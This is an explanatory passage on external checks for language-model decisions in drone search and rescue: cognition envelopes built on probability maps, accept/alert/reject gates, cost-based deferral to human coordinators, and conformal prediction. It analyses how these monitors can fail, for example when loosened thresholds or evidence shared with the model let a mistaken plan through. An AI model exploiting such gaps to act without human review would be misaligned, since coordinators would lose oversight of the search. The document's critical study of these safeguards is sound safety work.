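A claim that matches at least 70 percent of past cases must be the most common outcome for that type of person, so a coordinator could have read it from the lost-person profile. Someone who always gave the most common outcome, and only when its rate was at least 70 percent, would also expect to be right at least 70 percent of the time, which is about what the full check achieved. The language model may therefore have contributed nothing to the accepted claims. The study most needs a comparison with a program that always predicts the most common outcome, which Tan, Kurfess and colleagues discuss but give no results for.

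The check is clearly useful for stopping a coordinator from acting on a confident claim that has little support in past cases, and it shows the rate and the number of cases behind its decision. But if the check stops working, the designers let the system show the coordinator unverified claims. The coordinator would then be relying on claims that were right about half the time, so the screen should at least show that they are unchecked.

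### When the unusual answer is true

If 8 percent of people with dementia are found in mountainous terrain, a check based on historical rates will wrongly flag the right answer in that 8 percent of searches. Tan, Kurfess and colleagues also found the opposite error, in which the check wrongly let a claim through. In about two-thirds of these errors, the claim fitted the general pattern but missed something specific to the case.

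The most obvious factor missing from the rates is location. The 8 percent combines care homes on plains with care homes in the mountains, and the program takes the scenario into account only for a person's condition, not for terrain. Suppose the care home stands on a steep mountainside, and such a starting point is 20 times as common among people found in mountainous terrain as among those found elsewhere. The odds of mountainous terrain are then 20 × 0.08 ÷ 0.92 = 1.74, a probability of 63 percent. The agent's claim would be sensible, but the check would still compare it with 8 percent. The missing person may also keep going into difficult ground. *Strategies to Locate Lost Persons with Dementia* repeats a common observation that people with dementia "go until they get stuck".

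People also change their minds. Zhang and colleagues describe one of the real incidents behind ESARBench, in which a hiker injured himself on the Aotai Trail in China in 2021 and agreed with his companions to wait where he was. Several days later he climbed towards the summit and missed the rescue team. Another hiker found him, but he died of hypothermia while that hiker went for help. A model that suggested looking uphill would have been right, even though its suggestion went against the agreement and what most people expect of an injured man.

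Personal details should not always outweigh the statistics. *Missing incidents and the risk of harm in persons living with dementia*, a study of Swedish police records, reports that only 10 missing people, or 1 percent, were at a "hotspot", a place where their history and routines suggested they might be. Relatives may have checked some of those places before calling the police, which would lower the figure. Even so, a model's suggestion that someone has gone to an old workplace or a childhood home deserves some scepticism.

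When a claim is about a missing person's condition, the harm an error could do matters as much as its probability. Nearly one missing hunter in four is injured, so a coordinator would normally send someone with medical training, even though the hunter is probably fine. The printed algorithm rejects the claim that a hunter is injured because most are not, but it readily accepts the claim that a person is "well" because most people are. If the person is not well, the search may start too late. A better rule would be stricter with reassuring claims than with alarming ones, and would reject an alarming claim only if the outcome had been so rare in past searches that preparing for it would be a waste.

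A correct claim about terrain does little to narrow down where to send the drone. "Forest" could describe half the search region, and the historical rate for forest is the same whether the forest is beside the hiker's car or across a river the hiker couldn't cross. A check needs a map of where this hiker could be to distinguish between the two.

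## Checking a proposed search against a map of where the person could be

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues included a map of this kind in the clue pipeline they presented in April 2026 at CAIN, a conference on software engineering for AI. Suppose GPT-4o rates the backpack as relevant and proposes searching the stream bank. Before any drone changes course, an ordinary program estimates how likely the hiker is to be on that bank compared with the rest of the region. It then approves the plan, sends it to a person for review, or rejects it.

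### The parts of a cognition envelope

The researchers call this a cognition envelope, an external check that compares a model's proposed decision with independent evidence before anyone or anything carries it out. Their definition has five parts:

- The **proposed decision** (d) is the model's plan, such as searching Trail-10.
- The **evidence** (e) includes the last known point, the time since then, the type of missing person and the terrain.
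- The **validator** (M) is a program that doesn't use a language model. Here it is a probability map called pSAR.
- The **acceptability signal** (s) is the set of numbers the validator calculates for the plan.
- The **gate** (G) is the rule that turns those numbers into a verdict.

By this definition, the Cal Poly check of claims against 12,000 past cases is also a cognition envelope, with a table of historical rates as its validator. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues sketch another for cancer care, where a chatbot proposes treatments and the validator checks whether drug databases and clinical guidelines support them for the patient's tumour.

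Unlike self-review, a cognition envelope doesn't rely on the model that made the plan. The map program calculates walking times over terrain, so there is no reason to expect it to share a language model's errors about geography. The researchers suspect that self-review would suffer from the same problems it is supposed to catch, but they didn't compare the two methods on the same plans.

A safety envelope enforces only fixed physical limits, such as no-fly zones and a battery reserve. It would allow a safe flight to a wood across a gorge that the hiker couldn't have crossed. A cognition envelope should stop that flight. Engineers can follow established standards for safety envelopes, but the researchers know of none for cognition envelopes.

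Their envelope gate checks only the finished plan, so it has no direct way to catch a bad relevance rating. Checking the caption and the relevance rating separately could catch errors earlier, but the researchers decided this would make the system too complex and slow. When Cleland-Huang and colleagues got both a "yes" and a "no" on whether the same blue bicycle was relevant, the "yes" could have led to a plan to search a plausible stretch of trail, which the gate would have accepted. The "no" would have produced no plan for the gate to check.

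### From walking time to probability

The program divides the terrain into a grid and first calculates each cell's reachability, R, from how long the hiker would take to walk there from the last known point. Slopes, water and rough ground add to the walking time. R falls smoothly as the walking time increases, and the reachable region grows as time passes.

Among the sources the researchers cite is the geographer Waldo Tobler, who is known for a formula for walking speed:

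speed in km/h = 6 × e^(−3.5 × |slope + 0.05|)

This gives about 5 km/h on level ground and 1.8 km/h up a 30 percent slope. In half an hour, the hiker could walk 2.5 kilometres along a flat trail but only about 900 metres up the slope.

The next quantity is affinity, A, which represents how strongly features such as trails, shorelines and buildings attract a person of this type. The program uses 11 types of feature, each with its own strength and an effect that fades with distance. It multiplies the effects of all the features to get a cell's affinity. If a trail doubles a cell's affinity and a stream raises it by half, a cell beside both gets a factor of three. This may be too high when the trail follows the stream, because a hiker who stays on the trail may have no interest in the water.

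The probability for each cell is the product of the two:

p = R × A

with all the values scaled so that they add up to 1. A road beyond an impassable river has high affinity, but its reachability is close to zero, and so is the product.

Command posts already use simpler maps. The Norwegian Police describe the "bike wheel", which Norway's rescue coordination centre has adopted in its national guideline for land searches. It uses the international database of past searches to show where a lost person is statistically most likely to be. The planning point is the hub, the routes leading away from it are the spokes, and a statistical distance forms the rim. *Multi-UAV Search and Rescue in Wilderness Using Smart Agent-Based Probability Models* (2024) simulates how a lost person might move and compares the resulting map with one based on rings of equal probability. A gate could use any of these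 maps, but its results would depend on which one it used. Rings alone give the two banks of a river the same probability if they are equally far from the car, whereas a map based on walking time may give the far bank a probability close to zero.

### Adjusting for the size of an area

Drones search areas, not single cells, so the program groups neighbouring cells and adds up their probabilities. A large area would then usually beat a small one simply because it has more cells. To correct for this, the program divides each area's probability, p, by its number of unsearched cells, n, and scales the results so that they add up to 1:

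score q = (p ÷ n) ÷ (the sum of p ÷ n over all areas)

These invented figures for our hiker show the effect:

| Area | Probability of area | Unsearched cells | Probability per cell | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail | 20% | 50 | 0.40% | 0.40 |
| Stream bank | 15% | 60 | 0.25% | 0.25 |
| Lake shore | 9% | 50 | 0.18% | 0.18 |
| Ridge | 18% | 150 | 0.12% | 0.12 |
| Forest | 38% | 760 | 0.05% | 0.05 |

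The forest is the most likely place for the hiker to be, but it has the lowest score. That makes sense for a drone with half an hour of battery, because a cell on the trail is eight times as likely to contain the hiker as a cell in the forest. The actual system splits large areas into compact pieces, which would vary less in size than the areas in this example.

The score does not include the probability of detection, so it is too high for a flight along a stream bank that is mostly hidden from above by overhanging trees. Dividing by the number of unsearched cells works only if p leaves out the cells that drones have already searched. Otherwise, if drones had searched 95 of an area's 100 cells, the remaining probability for all 100 would be divided by five, and the area could wrongly appear to be the best one to search.

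### How the gate reaches a verdict

The gate uses three numbers. The first is the percentile rank, r, which runs from 1 for the area with the highest score to 0 for the one with the lowest. If the proposed area is in position k out of N, the natural formula is

r = (N − k) ÷ (N − 1)

The ratio to the top area is

ρ = score of the proposed area ÷ highest score

Normalised entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread, from 0 when one area has the whole score to 1 when all areas are equal:

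H = −(sum of q × ln q) ÷ ln N

For the five areas above, the sum is −1.43 and ln 5 is 1.61, so H is 0.89.

The gate needs both rank and ratio because either one alone can mislead. If one area has a score of 0.90 and the next has 0.06, the second area ranks high but is only one-fifteenth as promising. Rank also depends on how the program divides the map. Splitting the forest into ten equal pieces would raise the ridge's rank from 0.25 to 0.77 without any change to the ridge itself, while its ratio would stay at 0.30.

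The gate then applies these rules:

1. Accept the plan if r and ρ both reach their "accept" thresholds.
2. Otherwise, send an alert to a person if r or ρ reaches its "alert" threshold.
3. Otherwise, reject the plan.

Each of the four thresholds moves between a strict and a loose value as entropy rises:

threshold = strict + H × (loose − strict)

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues don't give the values they used. The thresholds below are purely illustrative.

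| Threshold | Strict (H = 0) | Loose (H = 1) | At H = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, rank | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Accept, ratio | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Alert, rank | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Alert, ratio | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The table shows how the gate would treat a proposal to search each area, given these values. The last column shows the outcome if the thresholds always stayed strict.

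| Area | Rank | Ratio | Verdict at H = 0.89 | Verdict with strict thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail | 1.00 | 1.00 | Accept | Accept |
| Stream bank | 0.75 | 0.63 | Accept | Alert |
| Lake shore | 0.50 | 0.45 | Alert | Reject |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 0.30 | Alert | Reject |
| Forest | 0.00 | 0.13 | Reject | Reject |

The area with the highest score always passes, however slim its lead, because its rank and ratio are both 1.

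### Why uncertainty lets more plans through

The researchers describe the moving thresholds as a way to involve people more when the map is uncertain. In the example, the number of alerts rises from one to two, but so does the number of plans that pass without anyone looking at them, because the accept thresholds loosen too.

The effect is larger on a bigger map. If 100 areas have almost equal scores, every ratio is close to 1, so only the rank matters. With the illustrative thresholds, the gate would accept 40 of the 100 areas, compared with 10 under the strict rank threshold, even though the map contains almost no information about where the hiker is.

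There is a reasonable argument for leniency when all the areas are about equally promising, because searching the fortieth instead of the first loses very little and interrupting a busy coordinator gains little. The argument is weaker when the areas look equal because the program lacks information. For example, the coordinator may know from a relative that the hiker is afraid of heights, which would nearly rule out the ridge.

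The ratio's threshold doesn't need loosening, since the ratio already rises as the scores become more equal. A simple improvement would be to keep the accept thresholds strict and loosen only the alert thresholds. In the example, the gate would then accept the trail, send the stream bank, lake shore and ridge to a person, and reject the forest.

Low entropy doesn't prove that a map is right, either. If a witness confused the hiker with someone else, the program's map may peak sharply in the wrong place. The gate would then apply its strictest thresholds and could reject a plan to search the right place.

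### What the gate did in the tests

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues tested the gate on plans from their ten vignettes. The clue lay near the active search in one group of tests, and they moved it far from the last known point in the other. They first ran the tests without updating the map after the drone found the clue.

| Position of the clue | Accepted | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
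| Near the active search | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Far from it | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The gate stopped plans mainly because the search area was too far from the last known point, the person would not have had time to walk there, or a barrier such as a river or cliff was in the way. It rejected far more of the plans for distant areas than for nearby ones, as its designers intended.

The percentages only count the gate's verdicts, so they don't show whether it stopped the right plans, although the researchers conclude that their approach can detect flawed decisions. Experienced coordinators would have to judge the same plans, without seeing the gate's verdicts, to establish how many of the stopped plans and how many of the accepted ones were inappropriate. If they approved of nearly all the plans near the active search, stopping almost half of them would be a serious waste of the coordinator's time.

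The distant clues are the harder case because the test designers made them relevant. If a little girl's red mittens are found far from where she disappeared, they may belong to another child, the last known point may be wrong, or somebody may have driven her there. A competent coordinator would want to know about the mittens in every case. In the Illinois vignette, the clue is a missing boy's red hat floating in a river. A current can carry a hat much further than a boy can walk, so a check against a map based on walking time could rule out a search near a genuine clue.

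The paper gives two different accounts of what happens to a rejected plan. It says that strict alert thresholds filter out weak suggestions before they reach operators, which implies that nobody sees a rejected plan. But its conclusion says that a person reviews plans that don't fit the map. If nobody sees rejected plans, operators lose 44 percent of the plans based on a distant clue, and some of those could contain the lead that would have ended the search.

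Some of the tests near the active search were easy. In the original version of the mittens vignette, the coordinates put the mittens only about 90 metres from the girl's last known point. Searchers following New Zealand's checklist would search that area on foot as one of their first tasks.

The researchers also ran each test at short elapsed times (10, 20, 40, 60 and 90 minutes), when a hiker on a day walk wouldn't be overdue yet. After a whole night, the hiker could have reached most of the region, so walking time would rule out much less of it. The map would probably be flatter and the thresholds looser.

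### How many tests there were

The paper's test counts do not agree. The description of the experiment gives 350 tests (ten vignettes × seven variants × five elapsed times), but the results section gives 360, with 240 near the active search and 120 far from it.

The 360 tests should not include the variants with an irrelevant clue, because the pipeline rejected all of those clues and made no plans for them. That leaves four variants near the active search and two far from it, which would give 200 and 100 tests at five elapsed times, or exactly 240 and 120 at six. Perhaps the sixth was each vignette's own elapsed time, such as the 180 minutes in the girl's case. Even then, the totals should be slightly lower, because the pipeline wrongly dismissed three relevant clues, and the researchers say they evaluated the gate only on clues the pipeline had marked as relevant.

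This probably makes little difference to the percentages. A bigger problem, as with the relevance ratings, is that many tests are near-copies of each other. Variants that leave the map and the clue's position unchanged get the same verdict if the model proposes the same area again. The 240 tests near the active search may contain only about 60 different situations (ten vignettes at six elapsed times).

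### When the clue also changes the map

The researchers then repeated the tests but updated the map for each clue before the gate checked the plan. The updates raised the probability around the clue, and the gate accepted more plans in both groups. Most of the plans it still stopped involved a clue in a place the missing person was unlikely to have reached in time. The researchers conclude that updating the map is important and could allow more autonomy.

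Updating the map is right in principle, since coordinators also shift probability towards a genuine clue. But a higher approval rate is no evidence that the plans were good. The same clue led the model to propose the area and raised the area's score, so more approvals were almost certain.

Suppose a drone finds a blue backpack in the forest listed in the table. The model rates its relevance as "High" and proposes searching the forest. The forest's score is 0.05, so the gate rejects the plan. Now suppose the update makes the forest 20 times as likely relative to the other areas. Its score rises to 0.51, the highest on the map, and the gate accepts the same plan. The score rose only because the model linked the backpack to the hiker. If the backpack belongs to someone else, the gate has approved the kind of mistake it was meant to catch.

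Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues warn that the envelope may rely on some of the same evidence as the model, which could lead to confirmation bias, and they suggest monitoring the quality of that evidence during the search. They also describe making smaller updates for less reliable clues. This requires a realistic estimate of how reliable a clue is, and the model's rating is a poor substitute.

A record of earlier ratings would be better. If only 30 percent of the backpacks rated "High" had turned out to belong to the missing person, the program could average the two maps, weighting the updated one 30 percent and the old one 70 percent. The forest's score would then be 0.09, which is just enough to send the plan to a person under the illustrative thresholds. That seems right for a backpack that is probably not the hiker's.

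Designers who have no such record could run the gate on both maps. A plan that passes on the old map makes sense even if the backpack is a stranger's. A plan that passes only on the new map makes sense only if the backpack belongs to the missing person, so the drone could take a closer look or the coordinator could ask the family for a photograph before anyone moves the search.

### What a plan costs

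The map program doesn't check how much time and battery a plan would use. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues give that job to a second part of the envelope, a simple program called the mission cost evaluator. Suppose a drone with 35 minutes of battery left detects a clue 3.5 kilometres away. At five metres per second, it would need about 23 minutes to fly there and back, leaving 12 minutes to search. A safety envelope might allow the flight because the drone can return, but the cost evaluator could prompt a person to decide whether 12 minutes of searching is worth using most of a battery.

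The cost evaluator would matter most after an update, when the gate accepts more plans. The researchers expect it to turn some of those acceptances into alerts, especially for distant clues, but they did not include it in the experiments. The evaluator is much easier to test than the map because engineers can measure flight time and battery use.

### Setting the thresholds from evidence

A team using the gate must choose eight numbers, a strict and a loose value for each of the four thresholds. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for testing and controlling such systems, argues that checks during operation should use thresholds calibrated in earlier tests and should not depend on a confidence score alone. For this gate, coordinators could judge a large set of plans, and the team could then choose thresholds that let through few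 of the inappropriate ones. The plans must come from many different searches. Even if 59 independent accepted plans were all appropriate, the team could be only about 95 percent sure that the error rate among accepted plans was below 5 percent, and ten vignettes provide far fewer independent plans than that.

The map needs its own test, because good thresholds can't correct a map that puts the hiker in the wrong valley. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues recommend testing the envelope as thoroughly as any other part of the system and auditing what it approves and rejects. A team could test the map on past searches by building each map from what planners knew at the time and checking how high it ranked the place where searchers found the person. Sava, Twardy and colleagues have compared simpler lost-person maps this way. The Notre Dame researchers have so far tested their map mainly in simulation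 and plan to try the complete system on real drones.

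## Rules for sending a decision to a person

Every plan the gate sends to a person interrupts the coordinator, and the drone uses battery while it waits for the answer. Deferral (passing a decision to a person instead of acting on the model's output) is worthwhile only when it prevents more harm than it causes.

### Weighing errors against delay

The general rule is to ask a person when the expected reduction in the cost of errors exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time plus the cost of delay:

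(m − h) × C > T + D

Here m is the chance that the model's decision is wrong, h is the chance that it is still wrong after review, C is the loss from a wrong decision, T is the value of the reviewer's time and D is the loss from the delay. C, T and D must be in the same unit. The two examples below use minutes of search time and count a minute of the coordinator's time as equal to a minute of a drone's. Their figures are only illustrative.

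Suppose the model dismisses the blue backpack as somebody else's. This judgment has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, review would cut that to 5 percent, and missing the lead would delay the search by 120 minutes. Review therefore saves an average of 0.15 × 120 = 18 minutes. The coordinator needs two minutes to look at the photograph. The drone continues its planned search in the meantime, so waiting adds only about three minutes of flying back. The total of about five minutes is less than the 18 saved, so the system should ask the coordinator.

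Now suppose the model proposes turning the drone towards the stream. The trip has a 40 percent chance of wasting 20 minutes. Review would cut that chance to 10 percent, saving 6 minutes on average for 2 minutes of the coordinator's time. Review would be worthwhile if the coordinator could answer at once, but they will be on the radio for the next ten minutes, and the drone has just enough battery to search the stream now. If it waits, it has to fly home, and the next drone will reach the stream 40 minutes later. The lead has a 60 percent chance of being genuine, so the expected loss from the delay is 0.6 × 40 = 24 minutes, and asking first would lose a net 24 + 2 − 6 = 20 minutes on average. The drone should go, and the coordinator should get a message saying so.

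*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how delay caused problems for software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for a research group. At first, an assistant either decided alone or handed the decision to its user and waited. This failed badly because users did not always reply and other people's plans depended on the answer. Later assistants followed planned sequences, such as asking the user, telling the others that the meeting will start late, and then deciding without the user if no answer comes. A drone could similarly send the photograph, keep searching nearby for three minutes, and then take a closer look on its own if no one has replied.

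The harm from an error also depends on whether the model misses something or raises a false alarm. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a program that estimates whether a river is too warm for salmon. They used illustrative penalties of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. With a perfect reviewer, an "all clear" should go to review if its chance of error is above 1 percent (1 ÷ 100), but a warning only if its chance of error is above 33 percent (1 ÷ 3). By the same logic, a person should review a model's decision to dismiss a clue at a much lower chance of error than its decision to follow one.

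If the reviewer is right only 90 percent of the time, the formula implies that no warning should go to review. The reviewer would wrongly cancel one in ten true warnings, with a penalty of 100 each, to avoid false alarms with a penalty of 3 each.

Delay grows with the number of questions already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) compares the expected loss from an error with the combined loss from the review and the extra waiting that one more question causes. If each review takes an average of s minutes, b questions are already in the queue and no more arrive, a new question adds s × (b + 1) minutes of waiting. With two-minute reviews, that is 2 minutes when the coordinator is free and 10 minutes when four questions are ahead. A doubtful plan may therefore be worth a question when the queue is short but not when it is long.

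A system that learns from human reviews when to accept its model's decisions gets no feedback on the ones it accepts, because nobody checks them. If the model happens to do well on its first few blurry photographs, the system may stop sending them for review, and the model's poor accuracy on them may go unnoticed. Saketos and colleagues' method starts from a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy and relaxes it as reviews come in. They tested it on mathematics and medical questions and assumed that the experts were always right.

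### How CAIRN decides when to ask

The 2025 system CAIRN, from the Notre Dame group, has rules for when a drone may act on a clue. It considers five strategies: searching around the last known point, along waterways, along trails, at places of shelter, or along the contours of the terrain. A program uses Bayes' rule to give each strategy a probability of leading to the missing person, based on the person's profile, the terrain and the weather.

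When a clue supports a strategy, the program updates its belief in that strategy:

new belief = old belief × (1 + γ) ÷ (1 + γ × old belief)

It divides the other beliefs by the same divisor, so that they still add up to 1. The factor γ represents the strength of the clue:

γ = 0.5 × relevance + 0.25 × confidence in the detection + 0.25 × confidence in the interpretation

Each of the three ratings counts as 0.8 for "High", 0.4 for "Medium" and 0.1 for "Low", so a clue rated "High" on all three has a γ of 0.8.

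Cleland-Huang and colleagues give two example sets of beliefs, one with a clear favourite and one without. The middle column shows the first set updated after a strong clue in the water.

| Strategy | Clear favourite | Same, after a strong water clue | No clear favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 65% | 59% | 23% |
| Waterways | 12% | 20% | 22% |
| Trail | 10% | 9% | 22% |
| Shelter | 8% | 7% | 21% |
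| Contour | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| Normalised entropy | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

One strong clue raises the waterways search only from 12 to 20 percent, and the waterways search would need three to overtake the region search. This caution protects against a single mistaken rating. But because no clue can have a γ above 0.8, it is excessive when a clue is nearly conclusive, such as a hat with the missing girl's name in it.

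The formula for γ is also flawed because it adds relevance and confidence. A clue of low relevance that the model is confident about gets 0.45, more than the 0.40 for a clue rated "Medium" on everything. The model's confidence that an object is an old boot should not make the boot stronger evidence. Multiplying relevance by confidence would avoid this problem.

If the drones find nothing after covering at least, say, 60 percent of a strategy's area, the program lowers the belief in that strategy by setting γ to minus the share covered. For the region search, 60 percent coverage would cut the belief from 65 to 43 percent. This calculation assumes that the drones could not have missed anyone in the area they covered. With a 75 percent probability of detection, the belief should fall only to 51 percent.

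Entropy then determines whether a drone needs permission. When entropy is low, a drone may act within the favourite strategy or switch to it, but any other switch needs a person's approval. When entropy is high, the drone may switch to any strategy whose probability is close enough to the highest, and only has to notify the operator. In the last column, that includes every strategy except the contour search.

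Cleland-Huang and colleagues call the first set of beliefs low-entropy, although its entropy of 0.69 is well above the middle of the scale, and they give no cut-off between low and high. A simpler rule, letting a drone choose any strategy within five points of the favourite, would have nearly the same effect. The drone would have only the region search in the first column and four strategies in the last. As with the accept, alert and reject gate, drones get more freedom when the person's location is less certain.

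CAIRN also runs a cost-benefit test. In one example, a drone sees a blurry red object in a tree that could be the missing girl's hat. The detour would take about two minutes, so the drone goes to look without asking. If the expected benefit doesn't justify an action, the system stores the image and position in a queue, where either a person or the planning program for the whole swarm can approve the action. The test leaves out the downside of waiting for an answer, so it covers only part of the general rule.

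Three advisory agents, each a language model with its own reference documents, review the plan before the entropy rule and the cost-benefit test apply. The safety agent uses military and NASA standards, the ethics agent uses data protection principles and Red Cross codes, and the regulatory agent uses US drone rules. Suppose a plan crosses protected airspace to reach what may be a capsized boat. The regulatory agent might object, the ethics agent might classify the violation as justified because lives are at risk, and the safety agent would assess the route. If the agents do not reach agreement, the plan goes to a person.

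If all three agents run on the same model, they may share its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that a decision is correct. An ordinary program with a map of closed airspace would catch airspace violations more reliably than a language model.

### The red-hat simulation

Cleland-Huang and colleagues tried CAIRN with GPT-4o in a simulated search for a small girl near a lake in the Rocky Mountains, an hour after she was last seen in a trailhead car park. Seven drones started with a region search and found a doll, which the model rated relevant, and spectacles, which it rated irrelevant. One drone inspected a red object in a tree, a task estimated to take ten minutes, and the system rejected the object. Then a drone found a red hat at the lake. This raised the system's belief in the waterways search, but not enough to displace the region search, so the system alerted a person, who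 approved the switch. One drone searched the shore, three searched the lake, and one of them found the girl playing by the water.

The rules worked as designed in this episode. As expected from the table, a single clue got a person's attention but didn't redirect the swarm. The episode provides almost no evidence of how often the rules work, because the researchers put the relevant clues along routes the girl could have taken, set the probabilities by hand, and reported no success rate and no comparison with a plain grid search. Their library of seven missing-person profiles, 20 clues and three locations could have supported such a comparison. The model was also slow. Each stage took 30 to 45 seconds, so the five reasoning stages would take two and a half to four minutes, longer than the detour to the tree in the first example.

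### Conformal prediction as a rule for asking

CAIRN's designers chose its thresholds by judgement. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases instead, and it comes with a guarantee. It works as follows:

1. Collect N calibration cases in which somebody has marked the right option.
2. Give each case a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option.
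3. Choose an acceptable error rate, ε. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. This score is the quantile, q.
4. In a new case, keep every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask a person.

With 99 calibration cases and an acceptable error rate of 10 percent, q is the 90th-lowest score. If q is 0.78, the system keeps options with a probability of at least 0.22. If the model gives 0.55 to searching the stream, 0.30 to searching the trail and 0.15 to ignoring the backpack, two options remain and the coordinator chooses between them. If it gives 0.80 to searching the stream, only that option remains and the system sends the drone there without asking the coordinator.

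If the new case is like the calibration cases, the options kept will include the right one at least 90 percent of the time. This is true even if the model's confidence is unrealistic, because a worse model produces a higher q and therefore more questions.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to robot planning with language models, in a system called KnowNo. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave should ask which one if the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic bowl. The language model lists four possible actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here" and applies the steps above to the model's probabilities for the five answers. The researchers used 400 calibration cases.

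In an office kitchen test, the robot used PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023, and the target was an acceptable plan 85 percent of the time. It chose one 87 percent of the time and asked for help in 67 percent of cases. Without help, it chose an acceptable plan 62 percent of the time. In a test without the physical robot, the weaker GPT-3.5 also reached 87 percent, but asked for help in 86 percent of cases.

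The guarantee applies to the combined decisions of people and robot, not to those the robot makes alone. In the kitchen, 13 of every 100 plans were wrong, and the robot acted alone in 33 of every 100 cases. If all the errors were among those 33, its error rate when acting alone would be 39 percent. A search team should therefore separately measure accepted precision, the share of decisions made without human help that are correct. The guarantee is also an average across all kinds of cases, so a model could meet it and still misjudge nearly every clue of one kind, such as campfire smoke.

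Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planning model further so that fewer options remain, and reports substantially fewer requests for help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has a vision-language model first list what the user might have meant, with a probability for each, which also reduces unnecessary questions.

Other researchers have adapted the method to long sequences of decisions, where one wrong turn changes everything the robot sees afterwards. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, give each calibration route a single score, taken from its worst step, so that the guarantee covers the whole route. In simulated buildings, they also measured how success rose as a navigation program got more help:

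| Rate of asking | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|
| Never | 71.2% |
| 6.4% | 76.9% |
| 32.3% | 91.1% |
| 68.7% | 98.8% |

The first questions helped most. Each one-point increase in the asking rate raised the success rate by about 0.9 points until the asking rate reached 6.4 percent, but by only 0.2 points between the last two rows of the table. The helper was a simulator that always knew the right move and answered immediately, so a busy coordinator would help less.

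### When a new search differs from the calibration cases

The guarantee depends on the new case coming from the same mix of situations as the calibration cases. If a team calibrates its system on hikers in summer forests and then looks for a child in a desert at night, q may be far too low, and the drone will act alone when it should send the decision to a person.

Feliren and colleagues measured this effect using the share of routes on which the options kept included the right move at every step. When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, this share was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When the test buildings were new, it fell below the target for all but one of the combinations of navigation program and dataset they show, although the average over single steps still met its target.

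In *INSIGHT* (2025), by Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, a robot arm in a toy kitchen had to request help when it was about to fail. In familiar conditions, a conformal rule caught 82 percent of the moments when the robot needed help, but only 32 percent of its requests were justified. When objects were moved or replaced, one version of the rule had an accuracy and a precision of 45 percent, the same as if the robot had asked every time. A small classifier trained on experts' labels for each step caught 78 percent of the moments in familiar conditions, and 80 percent of its requests were justified. However, it needed a lot of labelling and also got worse when conditions changed.

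In search and rescue, having too few calibration cases is as serious a problem as the differences between them. Step 3 needs at least 19 cases for a 95 percent guarantee and at least 99 for a 99 percent guarantee. With only ten cases, the required position is the eleventh, which doesn't exist, so the system has to keep every option and always ask a person. As with the gate's thresholds, the cases should come from different searches, and an experienced coordinator should judge the right option in each.

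Yu and colleagues suggest a fallback in which their program treats the chance of error as at least 50 percent whenever a new case doesn't resemble its training data. When they moved the program from one river station to ten others, it flagged every case for review. Reviewing every case had the lowest cost of any policy at eight of the ten stations, but only with a perfect reviewer who had unlimited time. A search in unfamiliar terrain would put the same load on one coordinator.

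### Asking about part of a decision

The coordinator may not need to review the whole decision. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, have a model assess every factor in a decision and then calculate which few a person should assess as well. They call this optimal human dispatching. In its simplest form, the value of asking a person about a factor is

value = β² × V

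where V is how much people's judgements of the factor vary in ways the model's assessment doesn't predict, and β is how strongly that unpredicted part affects the final decision. A model that is always too generous by the same amount leaves little to ask about, because a program can simply subtract the excess.

In an example with invented numbers, two factors affect how to interpret the backpack. Whether the hiker could have reached the stream matters more (β = 3), but a map program already estimates this well (V = 0.04), so the value of asking (β²V) is 0.36. Whether the backpack is the hiker's matters a little less (β = 2), but the model is poor at judging it (V = 0.25), so the value is 1.0. The coordinator should therefore be asked whether the backpack is the hiker's, and can answer or pass the question on to the family.

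Tan, Sagan and colleagues tested the method on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, splitting each review into ten aspects. The task was to predict each paper's average reviewer score on a scale from 1 to 10. When GPT-5-mini gave a score directly, it was off by 1.87 points on average. A statistical model using GPT-5-mini's assessments of the ten aspects was off by 0.70, and one using human assessments of all ten was off by 0.48. Adding human assessments of three aspects to GPT-5-mini's assessments also reduced the error to 0.48.

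The method chose evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed list of those three aspects would have worked just as well. A short, fixed checklist may also work as well for clues. Asking about the aspects on which the model and the reviewers would probably disagree most was clearly worse.

In this test, the researchers used a language model to extract the human assessments from existing reviews instead of asking reviewers questions. They say this probably makes the results too optimistic, and they do not claim that the method saves time. The method never selected ethics, because fewer than 4 percent of reviews discussed it. The researchers recommend choosing in advance a set of factors that a person always assesses. For a search, the danger to the people on the ground should be one of these factors, even if it rarely changes a decision.

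*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that the chance of an error is a poor guide to what to review. Its ranking also depends on whether the reviewer can do anything about the error, how much harm the error would do, and how much time and effort the review takes. For example, the system should not interrupt the coordinator at 2 a.m. about a doubtful clue across a flooded river that nobody can cross before morning.

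### How many alerts one person can handle

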